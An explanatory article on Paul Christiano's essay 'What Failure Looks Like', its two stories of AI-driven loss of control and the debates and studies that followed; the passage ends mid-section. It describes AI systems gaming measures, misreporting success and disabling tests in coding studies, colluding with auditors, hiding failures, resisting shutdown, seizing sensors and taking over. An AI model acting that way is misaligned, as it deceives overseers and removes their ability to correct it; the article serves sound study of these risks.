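# Paul Christiano's "What Failure Looks Like" and his view of takeover by many AI systems

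## Who Christiano is and what the 2019 post set out to describe

In March 2019 Paul Christiano, who then led alignment research at the AI company OpenAI, published a short essay called *What failure looks like* on web forums where AI safety researchers debate. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The essay describes two ways people could lose control of the future in a world that uses AI everywhere, without any one machine seizing power. In the first, society keeps getting better at pursuing what it can measure, while the measures drift away from what people care about. In the second, training produces some AI systems that seek influence, and at some point many of them stop cooperating at about the same time.

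Christiano remarked in passing that none of these concerns was new, but people have kept linking to *What failure looks like*. These forum posts date from April 2019 to March 2026 and include attempts to clarify the essay, a survey on AI risk scenarios and a piece on what failure would look like for animals.

### Christiano's work

Christiano writes on his homepage that he has a doctorate in statistical learning theory from Berkeley and used to run OpenAI's language model alignment team. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, he led alignment research there from 2017 to 2021. His best-known work from those years is on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that helped turn raw language models into usable chatbots. People pick the better of two outputs. A second model learns to predict their picks, which gives a score for any new output,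 and the AI system then trains to get a high score. METR's *Paul Christiano* credits him with leading the research on an early paper about the method, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*.

The score in this method is a prediction of what people will approve of, and people sometimes approve of things that are bad for them. So Christiano had practical reasons to think about how a measure can differ from what it is meant to measure, and his first story starts with that problem.

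After OpenAI he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the inner workings of neural networks as well as their outputs. METR, which tests advanced AI systems, began as a project of ARC. CDO Magazine's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Paul Christiano Named AISI’s Head of AI Safety* (2024) reported his appointment at the US AI Safety Institute that April. The U.S. Department of Commerce assigned him to design and run tests of the most capable models, focusing on abilities that matter for national security.

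The Alignment Research Center lists Christiano as its executive director. He is also a senior technical advisor at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, and became a non-voting observer on OpenAI's company board. In his government role, he recuses himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

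These roles matter when reading his recent statements, because he helps oversee one of the companies whose risks he assesses. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour they can verify. He gave the interview in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) that November as a private citizen.

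### The terms

Writers on this subject use several of these words loosely. The table gives each one a single meaning.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | An AI system is trying to do what its users or makers want it to do | An assistant who honestly tries to book you the flight you asked for, even if he gets the date wrong |
| Misaligned AI | An AI system that is trying to do something its users or makers do not want | A financial adviser who steers you to whatever pays him the highest commission |
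| Policy | The rule, learned in training, by which an AI system chooses its actions | A driver's habit of braking at amber, picked up in lessons |
| Proxy | A measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they care about | Exam marks, in place of learning |
| Reward hacking | Getting a high score in a way the people who set the score did not intend | A pupil who memorises a leaked answer sheet |
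| Deceptive alignment | Behaving well in training in order to pursue a different goal later | A new employee who is spotless through probation because he wants the keys to the safe |
| Influence-seeking | Tending to gain and keep control over resources, institutions or force, not only over people's opinions | A manager who collects budgets and committee seats until nothing can happen without her |
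| Correlated automation failure | Many automated systems cease to behave as intended at about the same time | One bad software update that stops the tills in every branch on the same morning |
| AI takeover | AI systems that do not share human values govern the world, whether or not people die | A king who still signs the papers while his generals run the country |
| Multipolar | Involving many powerful AI systems or actors, as opposed to one dominant system | A town with six rival supermarkets |
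| Takeoff | The period, fast or slow, in which AI goes from modestly useful to far more capable than humans | A child who comes to beat her parents at chess, over ten years or over one summer |
| Equilibrium | A situation in which no party gains by changing its behaviour alone | Everyone driving on the right |

Intent alignment is about what a system is trying to do, so a system can make mistakes while aligned or do its job very well while misaligned.

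The word "influence" has caused the most confusion. Dylan Matthews, who covered the essay for the news site Vox, took influence-seeking AI to mean AI that is very good at swaying people. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, objected in the comments under *What failure looks like*, and Christiano agreed that Vox had it wrong. He considered control of the military a central example of influence. He preferred "influence" to "power" because it was more specific and less likely to start a debate about what power is.

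Christiano gave an audience in Toronto his own test for AI takeover, which Wells (2026) quotes in *Driverless*. By this test, AI systems have taken over when they "call the shots" as humans do today and anyone who wants to stop them has about as much chance as one person trying to stop the US military.

### The picture he wanted to replace, and the speed that brings it back

Christiano opens by saying that AI catastrophe will probably not look like what he calls the stereotyped image of it. In that image, a powerful and malicious AI system takes its makers by surprise and quickly gains a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity.

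In Christiano's version, companies, police forces, ministries and armies use many AI systems daily well before anything fails. Nobody needs to have built a malicious one. Much of the public vaguely senses that something is going wrong but cannot fix it, so surprise is not the main problem.

Christiano had not ruled out the stereotyped picture. He told a commenter that he wanted to show failure under something like "business as usual", so that people could separate doubts about whether there is any risk from doubts about things that would make it worse, such as a fast takeoff, a war or people not paying attention. This seems a good way to argue, because doubting that an AI system could outrun the whole world in a month is an objection to the stereotyped picture but not to either of his two stories.

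The essay's setting does depend on takeoff speed, though, as Christiano says near the top. Both stories assume that AI is in reasonably broad use, which takes time because firms have to buy the systems, governments have to hand over tasks to them, and rivals have to catch up with the leader. If takeoff lasts for years, each generation of AI can spread through the economy before the next one arrives, and control ends up scattered over many systems. If it lasts for weeks, the leading laboratory may have a system far more capable than anyone else's before anybody has deployed it. Christiano writes that with a fast enough takeoff, his expectations start to look more like the caricature.

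He adds that the basic problems would be much the same, but would arise within one AI laboratory instead of across the world. The essay does not spell this out, but the proxy might be the laboratory's own score for good research, and the influence worth having would be control over its computers and over the training of the next model. He also wrote that he was scared even if takeoff is slower and people have several years.

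Even Christiano's "slow" case may happen quickly. He told Shulman that he expected AI capable of catastrophe to come only shortly before the singularity, the point at which technological change runs far ahead of human understanding. The period in which people lose the ability to steer events could then look brief to an onlooker. He said that if there is a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's whole energy output) in 2050, it is not clear that anyone cares what happened in 2048 and 2049. He conceded that his first story was misleading on this point. He had written about that period because it was the last in which people could still have done something.

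Since then, his expectations have moved towards the fast end. The summary of his 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast episode, "Preventing an AI takeover", calls his timelines "relatively modest" and gives them as a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In his September 2026 statement, he wrote that AI might take over all of AI research within several months to several years. He thought six months of AI-run research could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

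Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises the scenario that Christiano described to Patel two months later. In it, a rogue swarm of AI agents gains effective control of the company that made it and copies itself out of the company. Billions of copies then take control of internet-based infrastructure and overthrow the US government. Except that it involves a swarm, this scenario is very close to one that the 2019 essay mentions in two sentences and does not develop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, writes that the outline, apart from its timing, is close to what Christiano might have said in 2016.

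If Christiano's current view on the speed of AI progress is right, then the condition he stated in 2019 implies that a world with broadly deployed AI is the less likely setting for failure. The mechanisms in his two stories could still operate, but they would have less time and would act through fewer institutions.

### What the post is conditional on

Christiano says that these are the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment". That condition, which readers miss, applies to the whole essay. He did not think such a failure was the most likely outcome.

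He made this plain when Shulman pressed him on a detail. Suppose that people train an AI system to produce outcomes that look good on video. Christiano himself had written elsewhere that such a system might tamper with the camera. Was he now sure that no company would build one with that flaw? Christiano replied that his median outcome was that people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. (A median outcome is the middle of the range, with as much probability on worse results as on better ones.)

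Among the futures where people fail, his median was again a fairly mild failure. People solve enough of the problem to avoid the most overt disasters, such as AI systems that corrupt sensors or kill people, at least for what feels to them like a long time. They can also build AI systems that help defend them against other AI systems. He suspected that he and Shulman differed in how well they expected things to go. Someone who expects things mostly to go well will see the realistic failures as the ones that came close to success, while someone who expects them mostly to go badly will see the realistic failures as total. This explains much of the essay's tone, since the essay describes people who tried to make their AI safe and fell short.

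Shulman doubted that an outcome between recovery and near-total loss would last. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would at once use it to make better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, while people who had lost the power to undo the damage would go on to lose nearly everything. He could imagine one kind of middle case, a patchwork in which AI systems have taken over some countries while humans still control others. Neither man had evidence in 2019 about which situations last, so they were comparing intuitions.

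### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and a long-standing writer on AI risk, thought that the essay covered too little. There are many separate routes to disaster, he argued, and it is not clear that any single story captures most of the probability, even one as broad as this. He listed five cases that the essay leaves out or plays down:

- AI-powered propaganda makes all humans effectively insane.
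- Groups of humans colonise the universe with the help of their AI systems, and each builds its own utopia, which is either terrible or a waste of what it could have been.
- AI-run companies can merge far more easily than human ones, some country lets its whole economy come under one AI system for the sake of competition, and that system eventually turns on humanity.
- The same pressure to merge leads AI systems to fix their values early, in a faulty version of what humans value.
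- The stereotyped picture comes true after all, for instance because a great deal of spare hardware is already there when the last piece of general AI falls into place.

Christiano sorted these by how they relate to intent alignment. He counted the merging companies and the spare hardware as risk factors, which make the dangers in his essay worse without changing their broad outline. He counted propaganda, bad utopias and early fixing of values as different problems, because in each of them an AI system could be doing exactly what its owner wants. Solving intent alignment would not remove these risks, though it might give people AI systems that help with them. More generally, he argued that if AI drives most of the big changes ahead, many kinds of risk will involve AI.

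Dai thought Christiano had sorted the two problems backwards. The economics of merging seemed to him separate from intent alignment, and mass insanity caused by propaganda seemed an extreme case of Christiano's own first story. He has a point about propaganda, which may or may not be a failure of intent alignment, depending on whether the people using the system want it. If a government tells its AI system to make the enemy lose touch with reality and the system obeys, the system is intent-aligned and the government is at fault. But a media company's system that drives people mad by maximising the hours they spend watching fits the first story. Christiano's answer on merging is more convincing, because Dai's case ends with an AI system turning on the people it serves, which only a misaligned system would do.

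Part of the dispute arose because Dai misread "failure" as failure to prevent AI risk in general. He had missed the limiting sentence, partly because of a formatting bug on the site where he read the essay. He still maintained that readers remember a vivid story about one risk, and will take that risk for the main or only one to worry about unless the writer strongly emphasizes that it is one of many. The Vox article gives this some support, since its author read the essay closely enough to write about it at length and still misunderstood the second story.

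### His later texts

Christiano has gone on discussing takeover in public, and his 2026 statement returns to part of the 2019 argument. Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, he writes, and this could lead the agents to undermine human control, seek power and cover their tracks. That is close to the second story. The first story, about a whole society steering by its measurements, does not appear there. His main later texts and talks on the subject are these:

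- December 2021: a long interview on existential risk with Daniel Filan, on the podcast AXRP (2021).
- 2023: "Preventing an AI takeover", his first interview with Dwarkesh Patel.
- 9 September 2026: the personal statement on joining the OpenAI board.
- 9–11 November 2026: three public lectures in Toronto, on alignment, on keeping control of self-improving AI and on governance, which the organiser lists in the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*.
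- 16 November 2026: the second interview with Patel, in which he put the risk of takeover within a year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He also said there, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported, that laboratories should stop improving their training algorithms until they can keep them from being stolen.

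## The first story: optimising for what can be measured

The first half of *What failure looks like* begins by comparing two tasks, persuading Bob to vote for Alice and helping him work out whether voting for her would help create the kind of society he wants. A campaigner who wants to persuade Bob can try different messages and keep whichever work, or build a good model of his behaviour and search it for whatever would move him. Either way, she soon finds out whether she succeeded, and she never needs to know why a message worked. If she wants to help him decide, the result takes years to arrive and many other things affect it. By then, somebody may also have talked Bob into liking whatever he got. Christiano thinks trial and error cannot do this second job. The helper still uses data, but she has to understand what she is doing and why it should turn out well.

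His argument builds on that contrast, and it comes apart into four premises:

1. Trial and error works for goals whose results people can measure soon, and badly for the rest.
2. Machine learning widens the gap, because it can try a vast number of strategies. Human reasoning becomes weak by comparison.
3. Anyone who holds back loses ground. A country that puts the brakes on falls behind economically and militarily.
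4. People can repair a bad proxy for a while. As the world gets more complicated, the repair work becomes too hard for human reasoning and needs trial and error of its own, which again aims at something measurable.

If all four hold, powerful optimisation for easy measures ends up setting society's course, and what people intend matters less and less.

The argument depends most on the premise about repairs, because institutions have always chased bad measures and people have usually noticed in the end. For example, a city might judge its police force by complaints and by how safe residents say they feel. Christiano expects such a force eventually to hide its failures and suppress complaints. Today a journalist can catch this, and the city can add an independent survey of victims. But if AI systems run the policing, the survey and the complaints office, nobody can tell by reasoning alone which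 new survey would be harder to manipulate. The city therefore tries many and keeps the ones that do well on some longer-run score, perhaps fewer scandals over five years. That score is a better measure than the old one, but a force can also do well on it by hiding its scandals.

Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and educated people would disagree in good faith about whether the AI systems' goals were any worse than those that shareholders and corrupt officials already pursue.

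### The adviser, the auditors and the cameras

In 2021 Christiano posted a fictional story that follows this argument from the first automated factories to the end. AI systems run warehouses, design drones and train other AI systems, and at first it all makes sense to the people involved. Then the designs get too complicated for anyone to assess, so people judge them by their results instead: the company pays its shareholders, the account balance goes up, and the cities stay safe in the war games.

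Some things go wrong. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and regulators close the fund too late for many investors. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter when it brought in no revenue. In one war game, the drones let the enemy take a city as long as the enemy makes the messages from the city look fine.

None of this is hard to fix. Developers train the adviser with a large penalty for any fraud that comes to light later, and they use the corrected figures when an audit turns out wrong. They audit the auditors, and they add satellites and hundreds of cameras so that anyone who tampers with one camera shows up on another. The AI systems learn to treat this month's numbers as only a hint of what people will conclude next year. These fixes work very well, and people are healthier, richer and better educated than before by every measure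 they have.

But the systems are now aiming to prevent any report of trouble from arriving. For a time, AI watchdogs can still explain to people why some development is dangerous, and people act on the warning. Later, nobody can tell real warnings from bogus ones. Auditors trained to be sceptical always find a problem they cannot demonstrate, while other auditors never find any. Inspectors who take a factory apart cannot tell whether it makes widgets or weapons.

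In the end the machines take over the sensors. They break into the cameras, seize data centres and permanently replace the incoming records with good news, and they stop or kill the people who try to intervene. Their forecasts had ruled out any catastrophe that the cameras would show, so this one happens without appearing on them. To get better sensors, people would have had to think ahead and recognise a good idea before a disaster proved it right, which they had always been slow to do.

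Christiano did not think events would go this way. He wrote that alignment was harder in the story than he expected, society more competent and the outcome worse, and he put it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He suspected that a real society would be in a mess much earlier, with widespread fraud by AI systems. He also thought one of the least realistic parts was the assumption that every system keeps exactly the goal its training rewarded, which is for things to look good to people in hindsight. Systems might instead be deceptively aligned, in which case failure would probably come sooner. The story is therefore a poor forecast but a good test of the argument, because it gives people nearly every advantage. They still lose, since they can only penalise what somebody eventually notices.

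### The stumbles have already started

The adviser's fraud is reward hacking, which today's models often do. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight tasks in which models can cheat. In one, the model has to answer a batch of questions stored in files. One file is empty, and the model learns from the prompt that the checking program tests only whether there is an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and then made up a summary of an article that did not exist. In another task, the model can meet its sales quota only by logging invalid sales. All the frontier models they tested cheated at least some of the time in most of the eight settings.

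They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning, in which a model practises on problems and a program scores the answers. The rate of cheating rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170% of its earlier level. Some of the increase may reflect greater competence, because the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough into a task to cheat. Even so, the result is roughly what one would expect from Christiano's premise about machine learning.

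This also happens in ordinary work. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them, and seriously weakened the monitoring or review of its work in about 2%. Some agents claimed approvals that no reviewer had given. Others reasoned that they should not disable a test and then quietly disabled it.

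So far people can repair these proxies. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models hard programming problems in an environment that blocked every route to the answer. Nearly every model searched for it anyway, first in the project's history, then in its underlying storage, then across the whole file system. The models failed to reach it because the person who built the environment knew every place an answer might be. Christiano expects people to lose that advantage, though it is unclear how quickly they are losing it. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but found conflicting evidence on whether they cheat more often.

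### Do smarter agents serve their employers worse?

The economist Robin Hanson thought the essay conflicted with existing research on agents, the economist's term for people hired to act for someone else. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* treats AI systems as agents of this kind. Because agents may know and do things their employer cannot see, they can keep something extra for themselves, which economists call agency rents. Hanson found it plausible that people's losses to these rents grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If AI did twice as much for people, they would lose twice as much to it and still come out ahead. On his reading, Christiano needed the losses to grow so fast that people would end up far worse off than before. Hanson knew of no support for this in the research literature, where his search found 234,000 papers. Economists typically model agents as reasoning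 perfectly, and still find only modest losses.

He asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs someone to manage the kingdom. He argued that it is far from obvious that the child does worse by choosing a smarter adviser, or when all the available advisers get smarter.

Christiano replied that the child does lose when the king next door gets much smarter advisers. To keep up, the child has to defer more and more to her own advisers, because the rivalry has become too complicated for her to follow. He added that the standard models assume a perfectly rational employer as well, and that without this assumption a cleverer agent has the same kind of advantage as one with secret information. Hanson answered that some models do pair a limited employer with a perfectly rational agent, and that the agents in them don't earn huge rents. He said Christiano should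 produce a model if he thought otherwise.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson then reviewed this literature. After an extensive search and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the employer was less rational than the agent, which gives Hanson's argument very little support. They also asked Christiano whether his scenario needs enormous rents, and he said it does not. AI systems collect ordinary rents and together become rich, so humans hold a shrinking share of influence over the future even while their absolute wealth grows, at least if there is no conflict. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms. Research on agents measures how much an agent can skim off, but it doesn't cover what the agent does with the money afterwards. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the literature is consistent with Christiano's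 scenario but cannot show whether the later parts of it are plausible.

This deals with Hanson's main charge, but it also makes the first story milder than it sounds in the essay, where corporations end up resorting to extortion and theft. Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson's reading of the original wording was reasonable. They also passed on an objection from the researcher Ben Garfinkel that since the industrial revolution people have used more proxies and pursued them harder, and life has kept getting better. That is good evidence that heavy use of proxies isn't ruinous in itself, but it comes from two centuries in which people could still understand the institutions they were measuring well enough to repair them.

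### Could AI help people keep up?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, somewhat expected this first problem to be solved by default. To him, the argument seemed to assume that human reasoning would stay as powerful as it is now, but he thought people with capable AI systems would naturally use them to reason better. Christiano himself had been promoting this use of AI.

Helping someone reason, however, is one of the goals Christiano lists as hard to measure. An AI tutor trained with rewards for making pupils feel less uncertain will learn to produce that feeling. In the 2021 story, people have superb AI tutors and understand more than any generation before them, but their understanding grows very slowly compared with the automated world outside. Shah's hope therefore depends on the help coming early, while people can still check it, and being good enough for them to build the next round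 of help.

Someone else asked Christiano in 2021 why people could not keep working on alignment and replace the bad systems with better ones. He answered that they could keep working and still fail, because the problem might be very hard and serious money might arrive only a few years before it was too late. He thought that even if people had started spending a billion dollars a year on alignment in 2021, most of it might have gone to irrelevant work.

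### Bad machines or a bad system

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks the problem lies in how the systems interact. In his March 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, companies adopt AI management software because those without it fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another faster than banks and regulators can follow. They supply people with cheap goods for years, but eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need. Critch retells the story with different jobs automated first and reaches the same ending each time, because competitive pressure drives the process whichever company or machine carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If you distract one person, the rest keep going and she catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than hers. Similarly,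 aligning or shutting down one AI system may achieve very little.

Christiano could not see why a company would behave like this if its AI was really trying to serve the shareholders. He expected an aligned AI chief executive to tell the board where things were heading and, if food and oxygen were running out, to work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories. Critch replied that the board would have told the AI to stop checking in, because the meetings slowed the company down and rival boards had dropped theirs. Every board would like all the companies to slow down, but they fail to agree to do so. Critch also disliked treating alignment as all-or-nothing, because a system can be very nearly aligned and small errors compound. For example, 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

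When Critch asked which machines in Christiano's story were misaligned, Christiano said all of them were. Each does things it can easily tell its operators would not want. The adviser conceals a fraud, and the machines that build the sensor network leave holes in it for others to use. None of them was trying to help people but thwarted by the rest. They all wanted a world that looks good in hindsight, and together they get it.

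Christiano seems right about his own story, since better motives in the individual machines would have prevented each of those acts. Critch's case is harder to dismiss because his automated chief executive does what the board tells it, so it could be intent-aligned while the company drifts away from anything the board wanted. Christiano thought aligned AI would be enough to avoid this outcome, because a competitor gives up very little in the long run by preserving human values. Critch agreed about the long run but thought that, early on, companies that ignored human values could quickly outcompete the others. He wanted researchers to work on how AI-run companies and countries could bargain with each other.

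### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from companies to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present partly because people vote and shop, but also because these systems need people to do the work, pay the taxes, staff the army and pass on ideas. Once AI does all this better and more cheaply, that need disappears. Governments funded by oil already depend less on their citizens than governments funded by taxes, and a state funded by AI profits would be in a similar position. The obvious remedies create the same problem elsewhere. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people have money to live on, but the state gains leverage over them.

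Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano's essay, but they do not share its condition that intent alignment fails. They hold that societies can drift away from human interests even while each AI system successfully follows its local goals, so aligning individual systems is not sufficient. The two views differ less than they seem to, because an AI system can follow its local goal and still be misaligned in Christiano's sense, as his financial adviser was when it made the numbers go up. But the comparison with oil states adds a danger that solving intent alignment would not remove, which is that a government may stop needing its citizens even if its AI is perfectly obedient.

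In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that feedback in such accounts only pushes society towards catastrophe, without meaningful opposition, although people have often resisted new technologies and changed their course. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that AI-run police could predict and shut down unrest, and that those who refuse to automate lose out to those who automate. Christiano does expect popular movements for reform, but thinks most of them would be badly aimed. Both answers depend on fierce competition between states. In the 2021 story, people could for a time still have shut down the new factories if China had done the same, and Christiano later listed an advance deal among the ways they could have avoided the ending.

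## The second story: AI systems that seek influence and fail together

In the first story, AI systems do harm because they pursue the score that people gave them. The second half of *What failure looks like* adds systems that pursue a good score only as a way to gain influence. Christiano starts from existing examples of influence-seeking, such as living organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Anything that tends to increase its own influence will usually end up with more of it, so it can come to dominate a large system unless competition or deliberate effort limits it.

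### How training could select for influence

Machine learning searches through a vast number of policies and keeps refining the ones that score well. Christiano expects this search to find policies that understand the world in detail and can adapt their behaviour to achieve a goal. At that point, people can't infer a policy's goal from its score. A policy that shares its developers' goals will do well in training, but so will one that seeks influence, because developers deploy the systems that do well and discard the rest.

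In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Erich Grunewald wondered whether this was circular. If training favours behaviour that improves the score, why should it matter that a good score also brings influence? Christiano answered with the example of a policy that wants paperclips in the very long run. If the policy is competent, it will reason that doing well in training will get it paperclips. Training will then select the policy for its good performance, even though it never rewards wanting paperclips.

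Another commenter, John Maxwell, brought up an AI system that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game but chased power-ups instead of finishing the course. He asked why, if good performance is the best route to influence, the boat didn't finish the race so that people would trust it and leave it running. Christiano replied that he was more worried about influence-seeking that arises inside a system through selection and chance than about people setting a goal and the system discovering that influence would help. The boat is a better example of his first story.

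Christiano wrote that he didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. One reason to worry is that influence is useful for a wide variety of goals, while few goals match what a system's makers intend. This is weak evidence on its own, because training does not pick policies at random from all the possible ones.

Christiano makes a similar point himself, as a reason for reassurance. Training changes successful policies gradually, so a policy may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to score well by seeking influence. He replies that policies do eventually become that sophisticated, and if they still understand the goal imperfectly by then, training can raise their score either by improving that understanding slightly or by making them slightly keener on influence. Similarly, an office worker who half understands what her boss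 wants can get a better review next year by understanding him better or by wanting the promotion more.

This answer shows that both changes would improve the score, but not that training is equally likely to find them. Jan Kulveit, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggested that influence-seeking may take more computation than just doing the job, so developers could partly suppress it by penalising computation. He didn't know whether this would keep working as systems grow. Christiano thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to avoid it.

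### Why it would be hard to root out

The obvious remedy, giving more responsibility to AI systems that seem nice and straightforward, makes seeming that way the best strategy for gaining influence. A careless test for niceness can therefore make things worse.

Tobias Baumann, another commenter, pointed out that people and companies seek influence too, and that society usually keeps them in check to some degree. Christiano's next premise is that suppression works only while the suppressor understands more than what it is trying to suppress, which is why those checks may not last. A tax inspector can catch a fraud because she knows the tricks at least as well as the accountant does. Once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, the inspectors have to be AI systems too, and since they come out of the same kind of training, they may also seek influence.

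An inspector can have an advantage without being more intelligent, though. Developers can copy an AI system, run it through thousands of invented situations and examine its internal workings, none of which an inspector can do to an accountant. How much this helps depends on how well people can interpret what they find, a problem that Christiano's research centre works on.

Christiano did not want his argument to depend on the details of machine learning. If engineers build an automated company by tweaking it and keeping whatever works, that trial and error could also produce something that seeks influence. He thought it might help to avoid training a whole system at once on its final results, because people would understand its reasoning better. But once influence-seeking systems exist, a messy economy gives them more opportunities.

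### From good service to ignored orders

At first these systems gain influence by being useful and looking harmless. They earn money for their owners, or give sensible policy advice so that officials will consult them more often. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company runs off with the money, or a law enforcement system facing shutdown starts seizing resources to defend itself. People understand the danger in general terms, but they can't tell how large it is, and protection is expensive. Christiano adds that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to pay for protection.

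Eventually people depend on AI so heavily that they could not recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many systems fail together. Before that point, people would probably replace an influence-seeking system that misbehaved, so it does better by behaving well. After that point, it may gain more from such a failure than from continuing to behave well. Whether enough systems would turn against people at the same time is a separate dispute.

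Christiano expects the catastrophe to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first become impossible. A local shock causes a few automated systems to fail, which makes the disturbance larger. More systems then face conditions unlike those in their training, and they fail too. Frightened people also behave badly, and the usual incentives stop working on them. In the classic "treacherous turn", an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough not to. Zack Davis, another commenter, described Christiano's scenario as a treacherous turn spread piecemeal across society.

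The same thing can happen without visible destruction. As armies, police forces and ministries automate, leaders control them only through a complicated system. A general gives an order and nothing happens. The leaders panic and respond forcefully, but their response has to go through the same system. In 2021 Christiano described a similar default picture to Filan, in which a very rich person gives his subordinates instructions, somehow nothing ever comes of them, and he never works out whom to hold responsible.

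Two years later, he told Patel in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* that he still expected people to lose their understanding of the world gradually, and thought it reasonably likely that the failure itself would be abrupt. One possible example he gave was something like an ordinary coup. If an enemy is invading with a robot army, a country can't switch off its own robots just because they have started to act strangely.

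In its first days, such a catastrophe might look like any other breakdown of a complicated system, or like a war, since many humans would probably side with the AI systems. But after an ordinary accident, such as a continent-wide blackout, engineers repair the grid and nobody opposes them, whereas this catastrophe would leave people with powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably could not get rid of.

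Christiano says the boundary with the first story is less clear. A police system that hides complaints is still pursuing its measure, but one that fights shutdown might have abandoned the measure or might be protecting its ability to keep the numbers good. In a later passage, which a commenter quotes under *What failure looks like*, he counts the catastrophic versions of the first story as a kind of misaligned power-seeking and says that power-seeking is the main way the problem gets locked in. On this view, a bad proxy does lasting damage mostly when something powerful defends it, so the two stories are less separate than the essay's two halves suggest.

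### Reward hacking and deceptive alignment

Christiano's later accounts describe two ways an AI system could come to want control. One is reward hacking, which he explained to Filan using the example of an AI system that runs a warehouse. Reports on how well deliveries went travel back to a data centre, and months later developers use them to train the next version. If the system cares about those reports rather than the deliveries, it has a motive to falsify the delivery times. In the extreme case, it would want to control all the data sent to the data centre.

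The other route is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well so that training won't change its goal, as the policy that wants paperclips does. Christiano called this "radically more speculative" than reward hacking, and also more brutally catastrophic.

The influence-seeking systems in the 2019 essay mostly resemble the deceptive kind. With reward hacking, the case for worry depends less on the disputed premises about selection, because training doesn't have to happen to produce a hidden long-term goal. The system only has to treat its score as the goal, understand how people produce that score and recognise that controlling them would keep it high. Christiano told Patel that in the scenarios he cared about most, the system also knows that people would penalise its actions if they understood them, so it has to deceive them or stop them from correcting it.

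Christiano warns that penalising bad behaviour, the most natural response to it, may backfire. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers, he imagines an AI system that wrecks a server and receives a low reward after somebody notices. The system might learn not to do such things, or it might learn that if it does them, it must make sure nobody can ever give it a low reward. Both lessons fit the training data equally well, and Christiano thought it unclear which one training would produce.

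Christiano's interview with Filan shows why people might keep taking this risk. As in the first story, developers can fix each fault they find by judging results over a longer period. The remaining misbehaviour is too slow or too elaborate to have shown up yet, so a worried developer has no example to point to when colleagues ask why they should hold back a profitable product.

Christiano therefore did not expect AI systems to progress steadily from petty cheating to takeover. Petty cheating that gets caught is a mistake for the system, and training removes mistakes. When someone at the talk asked whether AI systems might first take over a single country, such as North Korea, he said that would surprise him. If it did happen, he hoped people would not just add it to the training data as an example of what not to do, since other systems might learn that they have to attempt something bigger.

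### Shulman and the robot armies

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman complained that the essay's phrasing misled readers into thinking no robot armies would seize control of the world. His evidence was the Vox article, which had confused influence with persuasion. It described the first story as one of human irrelevance, and the second as one in which society breaks down and the surviving machines go on giving advice that some people follow. Christiano agreed that the second story "really is more like Terminator". He also said the trouble with influence-seeking systems is that they end up in conflict with humans and may be much more capable, not that they get worse at their jobs, as Vox had suggested.

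Christiano was still reluctant to make armies central to the story. AI systems would have easier ways to win than a clean war, so he expected failure to come before a robot army could defeat a united humanity. Readers who pictured such a war might conclude that unity and stability would save them, when these would only delay failure. Shulman replied that AI would end up controlling the means of force either way, and that readers should know this. Christiano conceded that there had been a miscommunication about the end state and that his phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement, but he stood by the image of the ignored order.

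Christiano had already conceded that the slow decline in the first story could be brief. When pressed further, he suggested that a robot takeover might follow on the order of a year later, depending mostly on how early alignment goes wrong.

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, wasn't convinced that armies mattered so much. She could easily imagine AI systems taking over mostly by persuasion, with any fighting mostly between humans. So the takeover Vox described may be possible, even though it isn't the one Christiano meant.

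### Ngo's complaint about vagueness

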